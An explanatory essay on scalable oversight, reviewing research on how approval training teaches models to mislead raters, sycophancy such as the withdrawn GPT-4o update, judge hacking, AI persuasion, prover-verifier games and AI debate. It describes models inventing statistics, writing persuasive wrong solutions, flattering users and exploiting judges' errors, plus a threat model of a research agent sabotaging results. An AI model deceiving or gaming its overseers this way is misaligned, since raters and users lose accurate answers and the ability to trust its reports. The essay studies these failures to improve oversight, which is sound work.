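A model gets the same reward for any answer a rater approves, whether it is right or wrong. The overall approval rate is pa + (1 − p)b, so a model can raise it by being right more often or by making its wrong answers more convincing. In the third row of the table, raising accuracy by ten points would raise overall approval by six points, and so would raising the approval rate for wrong answers by ten points. In the first row, where the model is usually right, the same gain in accuracy still adds six points, but the same rise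 in approval of wrong answers adds only two. Making wrong answers more convincing therefore raises approval most on hard questions, where people also most need to rely on the reasons.

As training goes on, a model gains less approval from being right. Once raters approve 80% of wrong answers, a ten-point increase in accuracy on the hard questions raises approval by only one point.

All of this can happen without the model intending anything, because training strengthens whatever tends to earn reward. The reward model has learned the raters' consistent mistakes along with their good judgements. How much false approval rises depends on whether the model more easily learns to give good answers or answers that raters mistakenly approve, and only experiments can settle that.

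### An influential experiment and its flaws

The best-known experiment is by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models (7 billion parameters) on two tasks. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote programs to solve difficult coding problems.

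The team then had people judge the models' outputs from before and after training on 250 questions from each task. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. For the coding task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

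The reading task had two versions, each with a different reward model. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. For coding, there weren't enough human ratings to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest available tests. This imitated the students, who in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

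| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Coding, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were barely more correct after training. In the first version of the reading task, the evaluators were doing worse than chance by the end.

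The false approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they can't have risen because the remaining errors were on harder questions. People also kept trying. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs it wrote after training.

Before training, the model often undermined its own wrong answers, for example by defending A at the start and B at the end. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. The programs it wrote after training were also harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs could pass all of them. One such program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests. The earlier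 model's program for the same problem had passed 58.3%, but its layout was clear enough for people to find the mistake.

The evidence in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people is much weaker than it first appeared, though researchers often cite it. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training process had cut the passages to about a tenth of their average length. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from the remaining text. The reward model didn't see the passage at all. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time. Because the model mostly had no way to find the right answer, arguing better was almost the only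 way it could earn more reward.

They then repeated one version of the reading task with the full passages, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and a prompt that had the model reason before answering. This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward.

The missing text is only part of the explanation. When Chandna and colleagues put both flaws back but kept the newer model and prompt, accuracy stayed close to chance, but they no longer saw reward hacking, which they define as reward going up while accuracy goes down. That definition excludes a model that becomes more convincing while its accuracy stays flat, which is roughly what Wen and colleagues had reported. The rerun also had no human evaluators, so we don't know whether people would have found the new model's wrong answers more convincing.

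The coding result has withstood criticism better. The training process cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. But the critics say in a forum version of their article, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

Wen and colleagues replied there that many companies cut long texts in training, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters without time to check a long document. The second point is fair, since raters often judge an argument without reading its sources. It is harder to see why a developer would train a model to answer questions about a passage it can't read. I think the experiment shows what approval training can do when a model can't find the answer and the reward model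 can't check it. Some real questions meet both conditions, but the figures in the table shouldn't be taken as typical of training today, especially as the models were small even for 2024.

### Agreeing with the user

A model can also win approval by telling people what they already believe. Researchers call this sycophancy.

Suppose every question has two possible answers, and users say which one they favour. Their choice is right 60% of the time, and they approve 90% of replies that agree with them and 40% of replies that don't. A model that always agrees is right 60% of the time and gets 90% approval. A model that is right 80% of the time, whatever the user thinks, agrees with the user on 56% of questions and gets 68% approval. On these invented numbers, training on approval would favour the less accurate model.

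The effect should be strongest when the raters are the users themselves, because they may be asking about their own business plan or quarrel. Hired raters usually judge answers to other people's questions and have no stake in them. Chandna and colleagues doubt the evidence from hired raters, but they accept that training on user feedback has already led deployed systems to mislead people.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Small trials had suggested that users liked the new version. Some of the company's testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the numbers looked good and OpenAI released the update.

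Later that year, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in a preprint that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better and were more willing to use it again. Training the next model on this feedback would make it more sycophantic.

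Newer models may not have escaped the problem, as OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra on health questions involving a patient's opinion suggest.

### How fast does training find a judge's weaknesses?

Judge hacking is winning a judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, October 2026) compared two accounts of what determines how quickly and how badly it happens. One is the gap in ability between the model and its judge, and the other is the judge's own ability. The difference matters for human raters because the gap will keep growing as models improve, even if raters' own skill doesn't fall.

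All eight judges in the study were language models. Wang trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to solve grade-school maths problems, using 12 pairings of model and judge. The reward was the judge's confidence that the final answer was correct. The judge saw the solution but not the right answer.

For each pairing, Wang set a threshold at which the judge approved 80% of right answers before training, then tracked the false approval rate b at that threshold. The measure of hacking was

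fooled fraction = (b now − b at the start) / (1 − b at the start)

A fooled fraction of 0 means no change, and 1 means the judge now approves every wrong answer. With the smaller model and a 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of wrong answers the judge approved (b) rose from 0.27 to 0.86, a fooled fraction of about 0.81.

In one of the wrong solutions, the model correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then added these up to 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the solution.

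The judges approved more answers after training in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded this, but the model's average accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12 pairings. With a weak judge of 1.5 billion parameters, approval of the smaller model's answers rose from 68% to nearly 100%, while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 9%. With the 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family, approval rose from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%.

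Wang also trained both models with the correct answers as the reward. The larger one improved by about 5 points, but the smaller one showed no clear gain, so the judges may not be the reason it failed to improve when they provided the reward.

Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start tended to be fooled less in the end (rank correlation −0.69). Under the gap account, a bigger advantage for the judge should delay fooling, but in one comparison chosen in advance, the pairing with the larger gap reached a fooled fraction of 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner. Wang cautions that 12 pairings are too few to separate the two accounts formally.

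If the same held for people, training raters or giving them better tools would help even as models became more capable relative to them. There is good reason to doubt that the result carries over. In 11 of the 12 pairings the judge was at least as large as the model, whereas the worry is that people will know less than the models they supervise. The judges also never learned from their mistakes, while a person who kept seeing wrong sums might start checking them. The reward model in ordinary RLHF can't learn from its mistakes either, though, unless the developer updates it.

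### How persuasive are current systems?

The models in Wen's and Wang's studies were small. Much larger models can be more persuasive than professionals, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. Most of them discussed a British policy question with either an AI or a human persuader and rated their agreement before and after.

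The AI systems moved people's agreement by about 13 points out of 100, compared with a non-political chat. Members of the public moved it by 4.7 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3 points, although they had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. The debaters were still less persuasive than the AI when the researchers let them practise against it and see what it would have said in their place.

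The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

The AI was also better at getting people to act. In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21. The effects on opinion faded, though. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

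This kind of persuasion doesn't necessarily deceive people. Deceiving someone means leading them to believe something false, but the experiments measured charitable donations and policy opinions, which can't be marked right or wrong. Someone who donates after learning what the money pays for may have been persuaded by the truth. The researchers also told the AI to persuade by providing information, so the results show what models can do when asked, not what approval training makes them do unasked. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

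Accuracy mattered little, which should worry anyone who relies on raters. The number of claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people's sense of having learned a lot was linked as closely to false claims as to true ones. These people weren't trying to catch errors, and a rater paid to catch them might find more. But with 37 claims in a conversation of about 14 minutes, even a diligent rater would have less than 25 seconds for each.

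### Rewarding answers that a weaker checker can verify

One way to remove the incentive is to reward a convincing answer only when it is also correct. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI did this with grade-school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). When they trained a model only for correct answers, its solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable as it got better at the problems, and people with 45 seconds per solution got worse at judging them.

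Their method trains two models against each other. The prover is large and writes solutions. The verifier is much smaller, with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power behind it in the main experiment, and it gives each solution a score for how likely it is to be right. Each round goes like this:

1. The verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones, using problems with known answers and solutions from all the earlier rounds.
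2. The prover gets one of two roles for each problem. In the helpful role it should write a correct solution that the verifier accepts, and in the sneaky role a wrong solution that the verifier accepts.
3. Training adjusts the prover towards whatever earned the most reward in each role. The new solutions, including the sneaky ones, go into the verifier's training for the next round.

The reward that worked best compares each solution's verifier score with the average for that problem and role:

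- if the score is above average and the solution fits the role, the reward is the amount above average
- if the score is above average but the solution doesn't fit the role, the reward is minus that amount
- if the score is average or below, the reward is −1

A helpful prover that writes a persuasive wrong solution loses reward, and it loses more when the solution is more persuasive. In ordinary approval training, the same solution would have earned a high reward. The sneaky role gives the verifier convincing wrong solutions to learn from. In later rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training before it could fool the verifier.

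Training the helpful prover to write solutions that a small model could check also made them easier for people to check, even though no person took part in the training. People judged these solutions more accurately and quickly as the rounds went on. By the end they did about as well as they had with the starting model's solutions, though the prover was now much better at maths. They got worse at judging the sneaky solutions, which suggests that what fools a small verifier also tends to fool people, but that result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. The same pilot found no significant change in people's accuracy when the prover was rewarded only for the verifier's score.

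The prover trained to write checkable solutions solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

The method also needs an answer key, which raters of hard questions don't have. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained to write checkable solutions to problems with known answers would also do so for other problems, but they tested only one set of maths problems. The size of the verifier matters too. Training became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller, and solutions were accurate but hard to read with one as large as the prover.

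Kirchner and colleagues suggested that the tax might arise because the model has to find the answer and prove it in the same text. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) used a separate model for each task. They first trained a solver only to be correct. They then trained a translator to rewrite the solver's work so that a small verifier could check it, while keeping the solver's answer. The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right and the translated solutions got 56.9%, so the tax was almost zero. Their version of the original method got 22.3%.

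That comparison probably makes the new method look better than it is, because the 22.3% loss is much larger than the one Kirchner and colleagues saw. Kim and Lee say that not letting the model reason before writing its proof may have partly caused the loss. They also used small, old models and ran no tests with people, reporting only that the rewritten solutions generally became shorter and better organised.

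One drawback of splitting the jobs is that the translator has to defend whatever answer the solver gives, and here the solver was wrong 43% of the time. That puts the translator in much the same position as the AI in a consultancy experiment. Kim and Lee's reward penalises the most convincing rewrites of wrong answers, but this again requires knowing which answers are wrong. The translator also writes its argument after the solver has finished, so the argument may not reflect how the solver reached its answer.

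## Do people judge better when they hear two opposed AI arguments?

Debates between AIs sometimes help people judge better. They have helped most when the debaters could quote a text that the judge hadn't read. The evidence that they help is weaker when the debaters only know more than the judge in general. In two experiments published in October 2026, people read AI debates and then chose between a right and a wrong answer. They chose the right one about 58% of the time in one experiment and 51% in the other.

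### How debate is meant to work

Nobody argues against the translator in Kim and Lee's method. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed giving the model an opponent:

1. Two AI agents see the same question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent said the most true and useful things.
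4. The winner gains what the loser loses, and training adjusts both agents towards whatever wins.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two agents, Alice and Bob, debate where somebody should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge may never have thought about the passport, but can follow each point once an agent makes it. The agents follow one line of argument instead of listing everything relevant about Alaska and Bali. The hope is that a strong opponent will attack the weakest point, so an answer that survives the debate has probably survived the best objection.

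All of this depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, an agent does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can, because its opponent would expose a lie. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim is true in any particular setting is an empirical question.

They also show why a weak judge might be able to supervise much stronger agents. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. The judge can't check a million numbers. But Alice also has to say how many primes are in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two figures add up to her total. If her total is wrong, at least one of those figures is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two, and so on. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

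A judge who can only make quick calculations can directly check answers to problems in a class that computer scientists call NP. With perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE is probably much larger than NP. Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy, since people aren't algorithms and no real debater argues perfectly.

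In the one experiment by Irving and colleagues, the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two agents arguing for different digits chose the pixels. The agents could choose misleading pixels but couldn't invent any. The researchers note that debate works only if the evidence an agent reveals can't itself be a lie.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge can question one AI but hears only its side. They treat consultancy as a pessimistic stand-in for ordinary RLHF, because the consultant typically defends the wrong answer half the time, while a good model is usually right. Judges can therefore be more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but still less accurate than if they had accepted a good model's answer.

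### What separated the early successes from the failures

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, describe the results of earlier experiments as mixed. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran short debates on difficult questions about long texts. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used longer debates in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. People wrote the arguments in both experiments. In 2024, separate experiments by Akbir Khan and colleagues and by Zachary Kenton and colleagues used language models as the debaters.

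| Experiment | Set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, 2022 | One or two turns each | No significant gain in accuracy |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | Longer debates with quotations from a text hidden from the judge, who could ask questions | Judges did better than with consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Strong models debated a text hidden from the judges, who were people or weaker models | Judges gained, and gained more when the debaters were more persuasive |
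| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Weaker models judged stronger ones, with and without a hidden text | Without a hidden text, no consistent gain over the judge answering directly |

The hidden text seems to be the main difference. A judge who hasn't read a story can only guess the answers to questions about it, so almost any true quotation helps. A dishonest debater can quote selectively but can't change what the story says, just as the agents in the first experiment couldn't invent pixels. When the judge can see everything the debaters can, a debate adds less. Carro and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Ethan Elasky and colleagues, in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

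A consultant can quote the hidden text too, so supplying information can't fully explain the debates' success. The opponent must also have helped, most likely by quoting passages that the other side left out. But the successful debates differed from Parrish's in other ways besides the hidden text. They were longer, and Michael and colleagues let judges ask questions.

If there is a trusted source, such as a patient's notes or a company's accounts, developers who use debate in training could let both debaters quote it and have a program check the quotations. A rater judging a claim about Lojban grammar without a grammar book would be in a worse position, because both debaters could invent the rules.

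### Debate and mistaken beliefs

Carro and colleagues gave their debaters no hidden text. Their questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and lab-grown embryo models. Each question offered a true statement and a false one. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements, over three rounds of up to 100 words. People chose a statement, read the debate and chose again. The researchers recruited about 690 people, but excluded those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, and sometimes dropped people at random to balance the groups. They analysed 507 human judgements across five experiments.

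| What people did | Right before | Right at the end | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| Questioned a consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Read a debate, then answered a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with other people | 52.0% | 62.2% | .369 |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with two AI models | 50.5% | 57.1% | 1.0 |

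The p-values allow for the number of tests the researchers ran, and only the first is below the usual threshold of .05.

The best evidence for debate is that it mostly changed people's minds in the right direction. Of the 92 people in the first row, 54 began with the wrong statement, and 19 of them switched to the right one. Only four of the 38 who began with the right statement abandoned it. The consultant moved people almost equally in both directions, with 16 of 39 switching from wrong to right and 18 of 41 from right to wrong. It also raised their confidence from 57 to 73 on a scale of 0 to 100 without making them more accurate. Confidence rose less after a debate, from 58 to 68.

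But the final accuracy of 57.6% is modest. It is 53 right answers out of 92, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in eleven. The gain looks large partly because people found the false statements rather plausible and so started below 50%. Carro and colleagues also report no direct test of debate against consultancy for human judges. Chance could explain the difference between the final scores, which were 53 out of 92 for debate and 39 out of 80 for consultancy. The groups differ more in how much their accuracy changed, but the debate group started ten points lower and so had more room to improve.

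The researchers also asked people about the general topic beforehand, for example whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Correct answers to the specific question rose from 9 to 20 among the 45 people who began with a false general belief, and from 29 to 33 among the 47 who began with a true one. Neither change is significant on its own, and people who began with a false belief still got fewer than half right.

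Salman Rahman and colleagues had asked in 2025 whether debate could correct people's beliefs about more contentious subjects, COVID-19 and climate change. They compared judges who held mainstream views with sceptics, and found that debate did better than consultancy. According to Carro and colleagues, the gains were smaller than in their own study, although Rahman's judges started out more accurate. The gains may have been smaller because people are more attached to their views on vaccines than to their views on mirror-image molecules. The studies also differed in how many debates each participant judged, several in Rahman's and one in Carro's.

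Some of Carro's questions may not have had a clear right answer. One was about US policy on commercial supersonic flight in the 1970s. The statement labelled true was that the government banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market. The one labelled false was that it publicly funded exploratory research, then shifted priorities after deciding that such flight wasn't viable. But the government did fund an American supersonic airliner, the Boeing 2707, until Congress ended the funding in 1971, so a well-informed judge might have hesitated. The researchers wrote the statements from reliable sources, but no experts in the subjects checked them.

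Language models were less consistent judges than people. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be chance, and Gemma 3, a small model from Google, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. This inconsistency is a problem for the original proposal, because Irving and colleagues expected a trained model to judge most debates in place of people. Carro and colleagues suggest that strong models already knew most of the facts and had little to gain, but that doesn't explain why some of them lost accuracy.

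### Planting bad rhetoric in a debate

A judge who can recognise the truth when someone points it out may still side with the debater who performs better. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, after registering their main hypothesis and methods in advance. For each of four short detective stories, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each of 369 people read one debate, but not the story, and said who was guilty.

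In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to include one of four devices:

- Anchoring means picking one early fact and measuring everything else against it.
- Jargon means dressing up ordinary facts in technical terms, such as calling a small mix-up over times a "localized temporal inconsistency".
- Fallacies included false dilemmas and sweeping conclusions from a single incident.
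- Verbosity means making the case longer by adding another reason, with facts to support it.

The debater accusing the culprit used the device in half of these debates, and the debater accusing the innocent suspect used it in the other half. This let the researchers separate the effect of the device from the effect of being right.

| Device | Shift towards the side using it, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
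|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 | .105 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 | .201 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 | .201 |
| Verbosity | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 | .052 |
| All four together | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 | .002 |

Only the combined effect is statistically significant. The experiment can't show that any particular device works or that one works better than another, because only 72 to 76 people saw each.

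People chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when that speaker used a device and 49.7% when the second speaker did. The shift is half the difference, or 8.6 points. In debates where neither speaker used a device, people chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time. Compared with those debates, the devices helped the second speaker a lot and the first speaker not at all. But only 72 people read debates without a device, so this imbalance may be due to chance.

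It is clearly a mistake to be swayed by jargon or fallacies. This is less clear for the verbose arguments, which contained an extra relevant reason and extra facts from the story. Someone who hears more evidence of a suspect's guilt has some reason to think the suspect is guilty. Verbosity had the largest estimated effect of these devices.

A more serious limitation is that the opponents couldn't answer the devices, because the researchers rewrote one side's arguments and left the other side's unchanged. If a debater wrongly claimed that there were only two possibilities, its opponent would never mention a third. Debate is supposed to work because the opponent points such things out. The experiment shows that people who read both sides can still be swayed by rhetoric that nobody challenges, but it did not test whether a good reply would have undone the effect. These devices may also be more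 effective than typical ones, because the researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none the other way.

I find the accuracy in the unmanipulated debates at least as worrying. People identified the culprit in 37 of 72 cases, or 51%. The debaters had read a story that the judges hadn't, the condition that seemed to favour debate in earlier experiments. But both sides retold the story in their opening speeches, so the judges had most of the facts and the hard part was working out what they implied. The researchers had also picked the innocent suspect whom readers of the original story most often blamed. Debate may be much better at revealing hidden facts to a judge than at helping the judge reason about them.

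### Which judges did better?

Judges who relied on physical evidence seemed to do much better than the rest. Liu and colleagues analysed written explanations from 242 people. Of the 56 who relied mainly on physical evidence, 77% were right, compared with 46% of the others, who mostly cited things like opportunity or suspicious behaviour. This difference might suggest that developers should tell judges to look for physical evidence.

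The results for individual stories don't support that advice very well. Of the 56 people who cited physical evidence, 53 judged one of the two easier stories. In the story about a missing quarterback, they did slightly worse than the others (12 of 19 were right, against 31 of 41). Nearly all the advantage came from the story about a stolen necklace, where 29 of 34 were right, against 4 of 16 of the others. The clue to the culprit in that story was marks left by a heel, while many of the people who got it wrong were thinking about a colonel's large pockets, so choosing the right clue was much the same as choosing the right suspect. Citing physical evidence didn't protect people from the planted rhetoric either. In the manipulated debates, 31 of the 45 people who relied on physical evidence sided with the debater who used the rhetorical device.

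The effect of speaking order has a similar problem. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, which Liu and colleagues describe as a substantial order effect. But they never swapped the order within a story. The side accusing the real culprit spoke first in the quarterback and necklace stories and second in the other two, which may simply have been harder. Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by having the debaters write each round at the same time and swapping the order of the arguments in half of the debates.

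Spotting the rhetoric may have helped people resist it a little. Of the 297 people who read a manipulated debate, 88 later identified which side had used a rhetorical device. They had agreed with that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, but were no more likely to have found the culprit. The researchers asked about bias only after people had decided, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. People who said they knew the device agreed with the side that used it as often as people who didn't, and people with experience of judging debates were no more accurate than those without it.

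The two studies had different results on whether confidence is a sign of accuracy. Carro and colleagues found that people who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone in the same pool. In the detective experiment, people who gave the top two confidence ratings were right less than half the time. A developer who wants to use only confident judgements would first need to check that they are more likely to be right on the task.

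The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, on research at Anthropic and elsewhere, describes the hope that human judges will fully understand why an answer is correct, using the models as tools instead of deferring to them. This is a higher goal than a correct verdict, and counting correct verdicts can't show whether judges have reached it. Their written explanations are better evidence of understanding, but they aren't encouraging. Of the 242 people, 17 gave a hunch or no reason, and one chose a suspect partly because both the judge and the suspect were reserved.

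### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Even a perfectly rational judge could have trouble with some debates. In the prime-counting example, Bob wins because he can tell which half of Alice's count is wrong. If he knew only that the total was wrong, he would have to guess which half to challenge.

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano had people debate physics questions that are simple but have surprising answers, and came across what they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater presents a long argument for a false conclusion, say one with 100 steps that each look plausible. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false and can tell the judge that at least one step must be wrong, but can't say which. The dishonest debater may not know where the flaw is either.

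If the judge assumes an argument is sound because nobody has raised a specific objection, the dishonest side wins, but a judge who distrusts every long argument will also reject sound ones. Building a plausible argument with a hidden flaw also takes far less effort than finding the flaw, which contradicts the claim underlying debate that refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

The amount of work matters because developers have to be able to build the honest debater. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the original theory assumed an honest debater that could carry out an exponential number of steps. If the number of steps doubles with each unit added to a problem's size, a problem of size 50 takes about a million billion steps. Their protocols need only a polynomial number, such as the square of the problem's size,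 which would be 2,500 in this example. The honest debater can win within that limit even when the dishonest debater can take exponentially many steps.

The same three researchers published a reply to obfuscated arguments in 2025, in a separate paper that Carro and colleagues cite. In their prover–estimator debate, the prover makes a claim and breaks it down into smaller claims that would support it. The estimator only estimates how likely each smaller claim is to be true, and doesn't have to find a flaw. The debate then moves to one of those claims, and the prover tries to show that the estimate is wrong. The prover breaks that claim down in the same way, and the process repeats until what remains is simple enough for a person to judge.

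Suppose a dishonest prover presents the 100-step argument. The estimator can give each step a 99% chance of being true. If the steps are independent and the conclusion needs all of them, the conclusion's chance of being true is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so the estimator has cast doubt on the conclusion without saying where the flaw is. The prover could win by showing that some particular estimate is wrong, but it doesn't know which step is flawed either, so it has nothing to attack.

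The weakness is that a true argument with 100 steps would also come out at 37%, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues have to assume that the honest prover's argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion. An argument supported by several independent lines of evidence might be stable. For example, a diagnosis based on three separate signs of a clot could survive small doubts about each of them. An argument in which every one of many steps has to hold, as may be the case for a long derivation in physics, is not stable, and some truths may have no other kind of argument.

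It isn't clear how often obfuscated arguments will come up in practice. Michael and colleagues suggested that future debates on harder questions could show whether such arguments become an obstacle. The debates in Carro's and Liu's experiments were far too short to test this.

### Training models through debate

In most of the experiments with people, the debaters were existing models following instructions. But debate was originally a training method, and its value ultimately depends on whether models trained this way become more honest. Once trained, a model could answer questions without debating each one.

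The early results come from AI judges and are mixed. Carro and colleagues report that in 2024 Samuel Arnesen and colleagues made judges more accurate by training a model to debate against itself. In 2026 L. Wells and colleagues trained debaters on mathematical problems with a weaker language model as the judge. The answers became more accurate, but the debaters also learned to hack the judge. The same year, Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback. Carro and colleagues call this result the first evidence of its kind.

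These two findings are compatible, because an opponent that gains by exposing tricks may make them succeed less often without making them useless. Debate gives someone an incentive to tell the judge that a sum is wrong, which ordinary approval training does not, but the judge still has to believe the right debater. Models also get many attempts during training to learn what a judge believes, so they could start to use a trick routinely even if it shifts verdicts by only a few points in a single experiment.

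*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what debate training would have to achieve. A safety case is a structured argument that a system won't cause serious harm. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. The safety case makes four claims: the agent has become good at debate, being good at debate means that it is mostly honest, it won't become much less honest once it is in use, and the company's work can tolerate some errors. The paper presents this argument as a sketch and lists the research problems that need to be solved before it would be convincing.

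The experiments with people are mainly evidence about the claim that being good at debate means being honest. If judges reward jargon, an agent can become good at debate by learning to use jargon well. The company could still tolerate occasional mistakes in its research, but sabotage might be concentrated in the few results that matter most.

### Would a jury help?

If one judge makes mistakes, several might make fewer. Suppose three people judge the same debate separately, and each has a chance p of being right. The chance that the majority is right is

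3p² − 2p³

Majority voting strengthens people's existing tendency to be right or wrong. If each person is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time, but if each person is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35% of the time.

Carro and colleagues calculated how juries would have done by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The groups existed only in the analysis, and no one voted as a group. The majority was right in 31 groups (43.1%) before the debate and 45 (62.5%) after it. When the researchers weighted each person's answer by their confidence, the number of correct groups rose from 33 (45.8%) to 47 (65.3%). Both gains had a p-value of .028. Weighted voting was the most accurate method they tried with people, but it beat the simple majority by only two groups.

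Discussing the debate in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes did not make people more accurate. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it, although their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Separate votes would be easier to collect and seem to be at least as accurate.

In 2026 Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues argued that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that juries of varied people or models might reduce this danger. A jury tends to cancel out random errors but not errors that all its members make. Carro's experiments with AI juries fit this argument. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, their accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be chance. When the seven jurors were a mixture of models with different invented backgrounds, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers changed the models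 and the backgrounds together, so they can't say which helped.

In discussions among copies, the majority's view tended to win whether or not it was right. In panels of three, a lone juror with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a lone juror with the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. With mixed jurors, these figures were roughly reversed, but the difference between the two kinds of panel was clear only in panels of seven.

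A human jury would do better than a single person on some questions and worse on others. In the detective experiment, 72% of people identified the culprit in the quarterback story, so by the formula a jury of three would be right about 81% of the time. In a story about a missing briefcase, only 29% did, so a jury would be right about 20% of the time. A developer who doesn't know the answers can't tell which kind of question a jury is facing.

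## Do AI critics and checking aids make raters more accurate?

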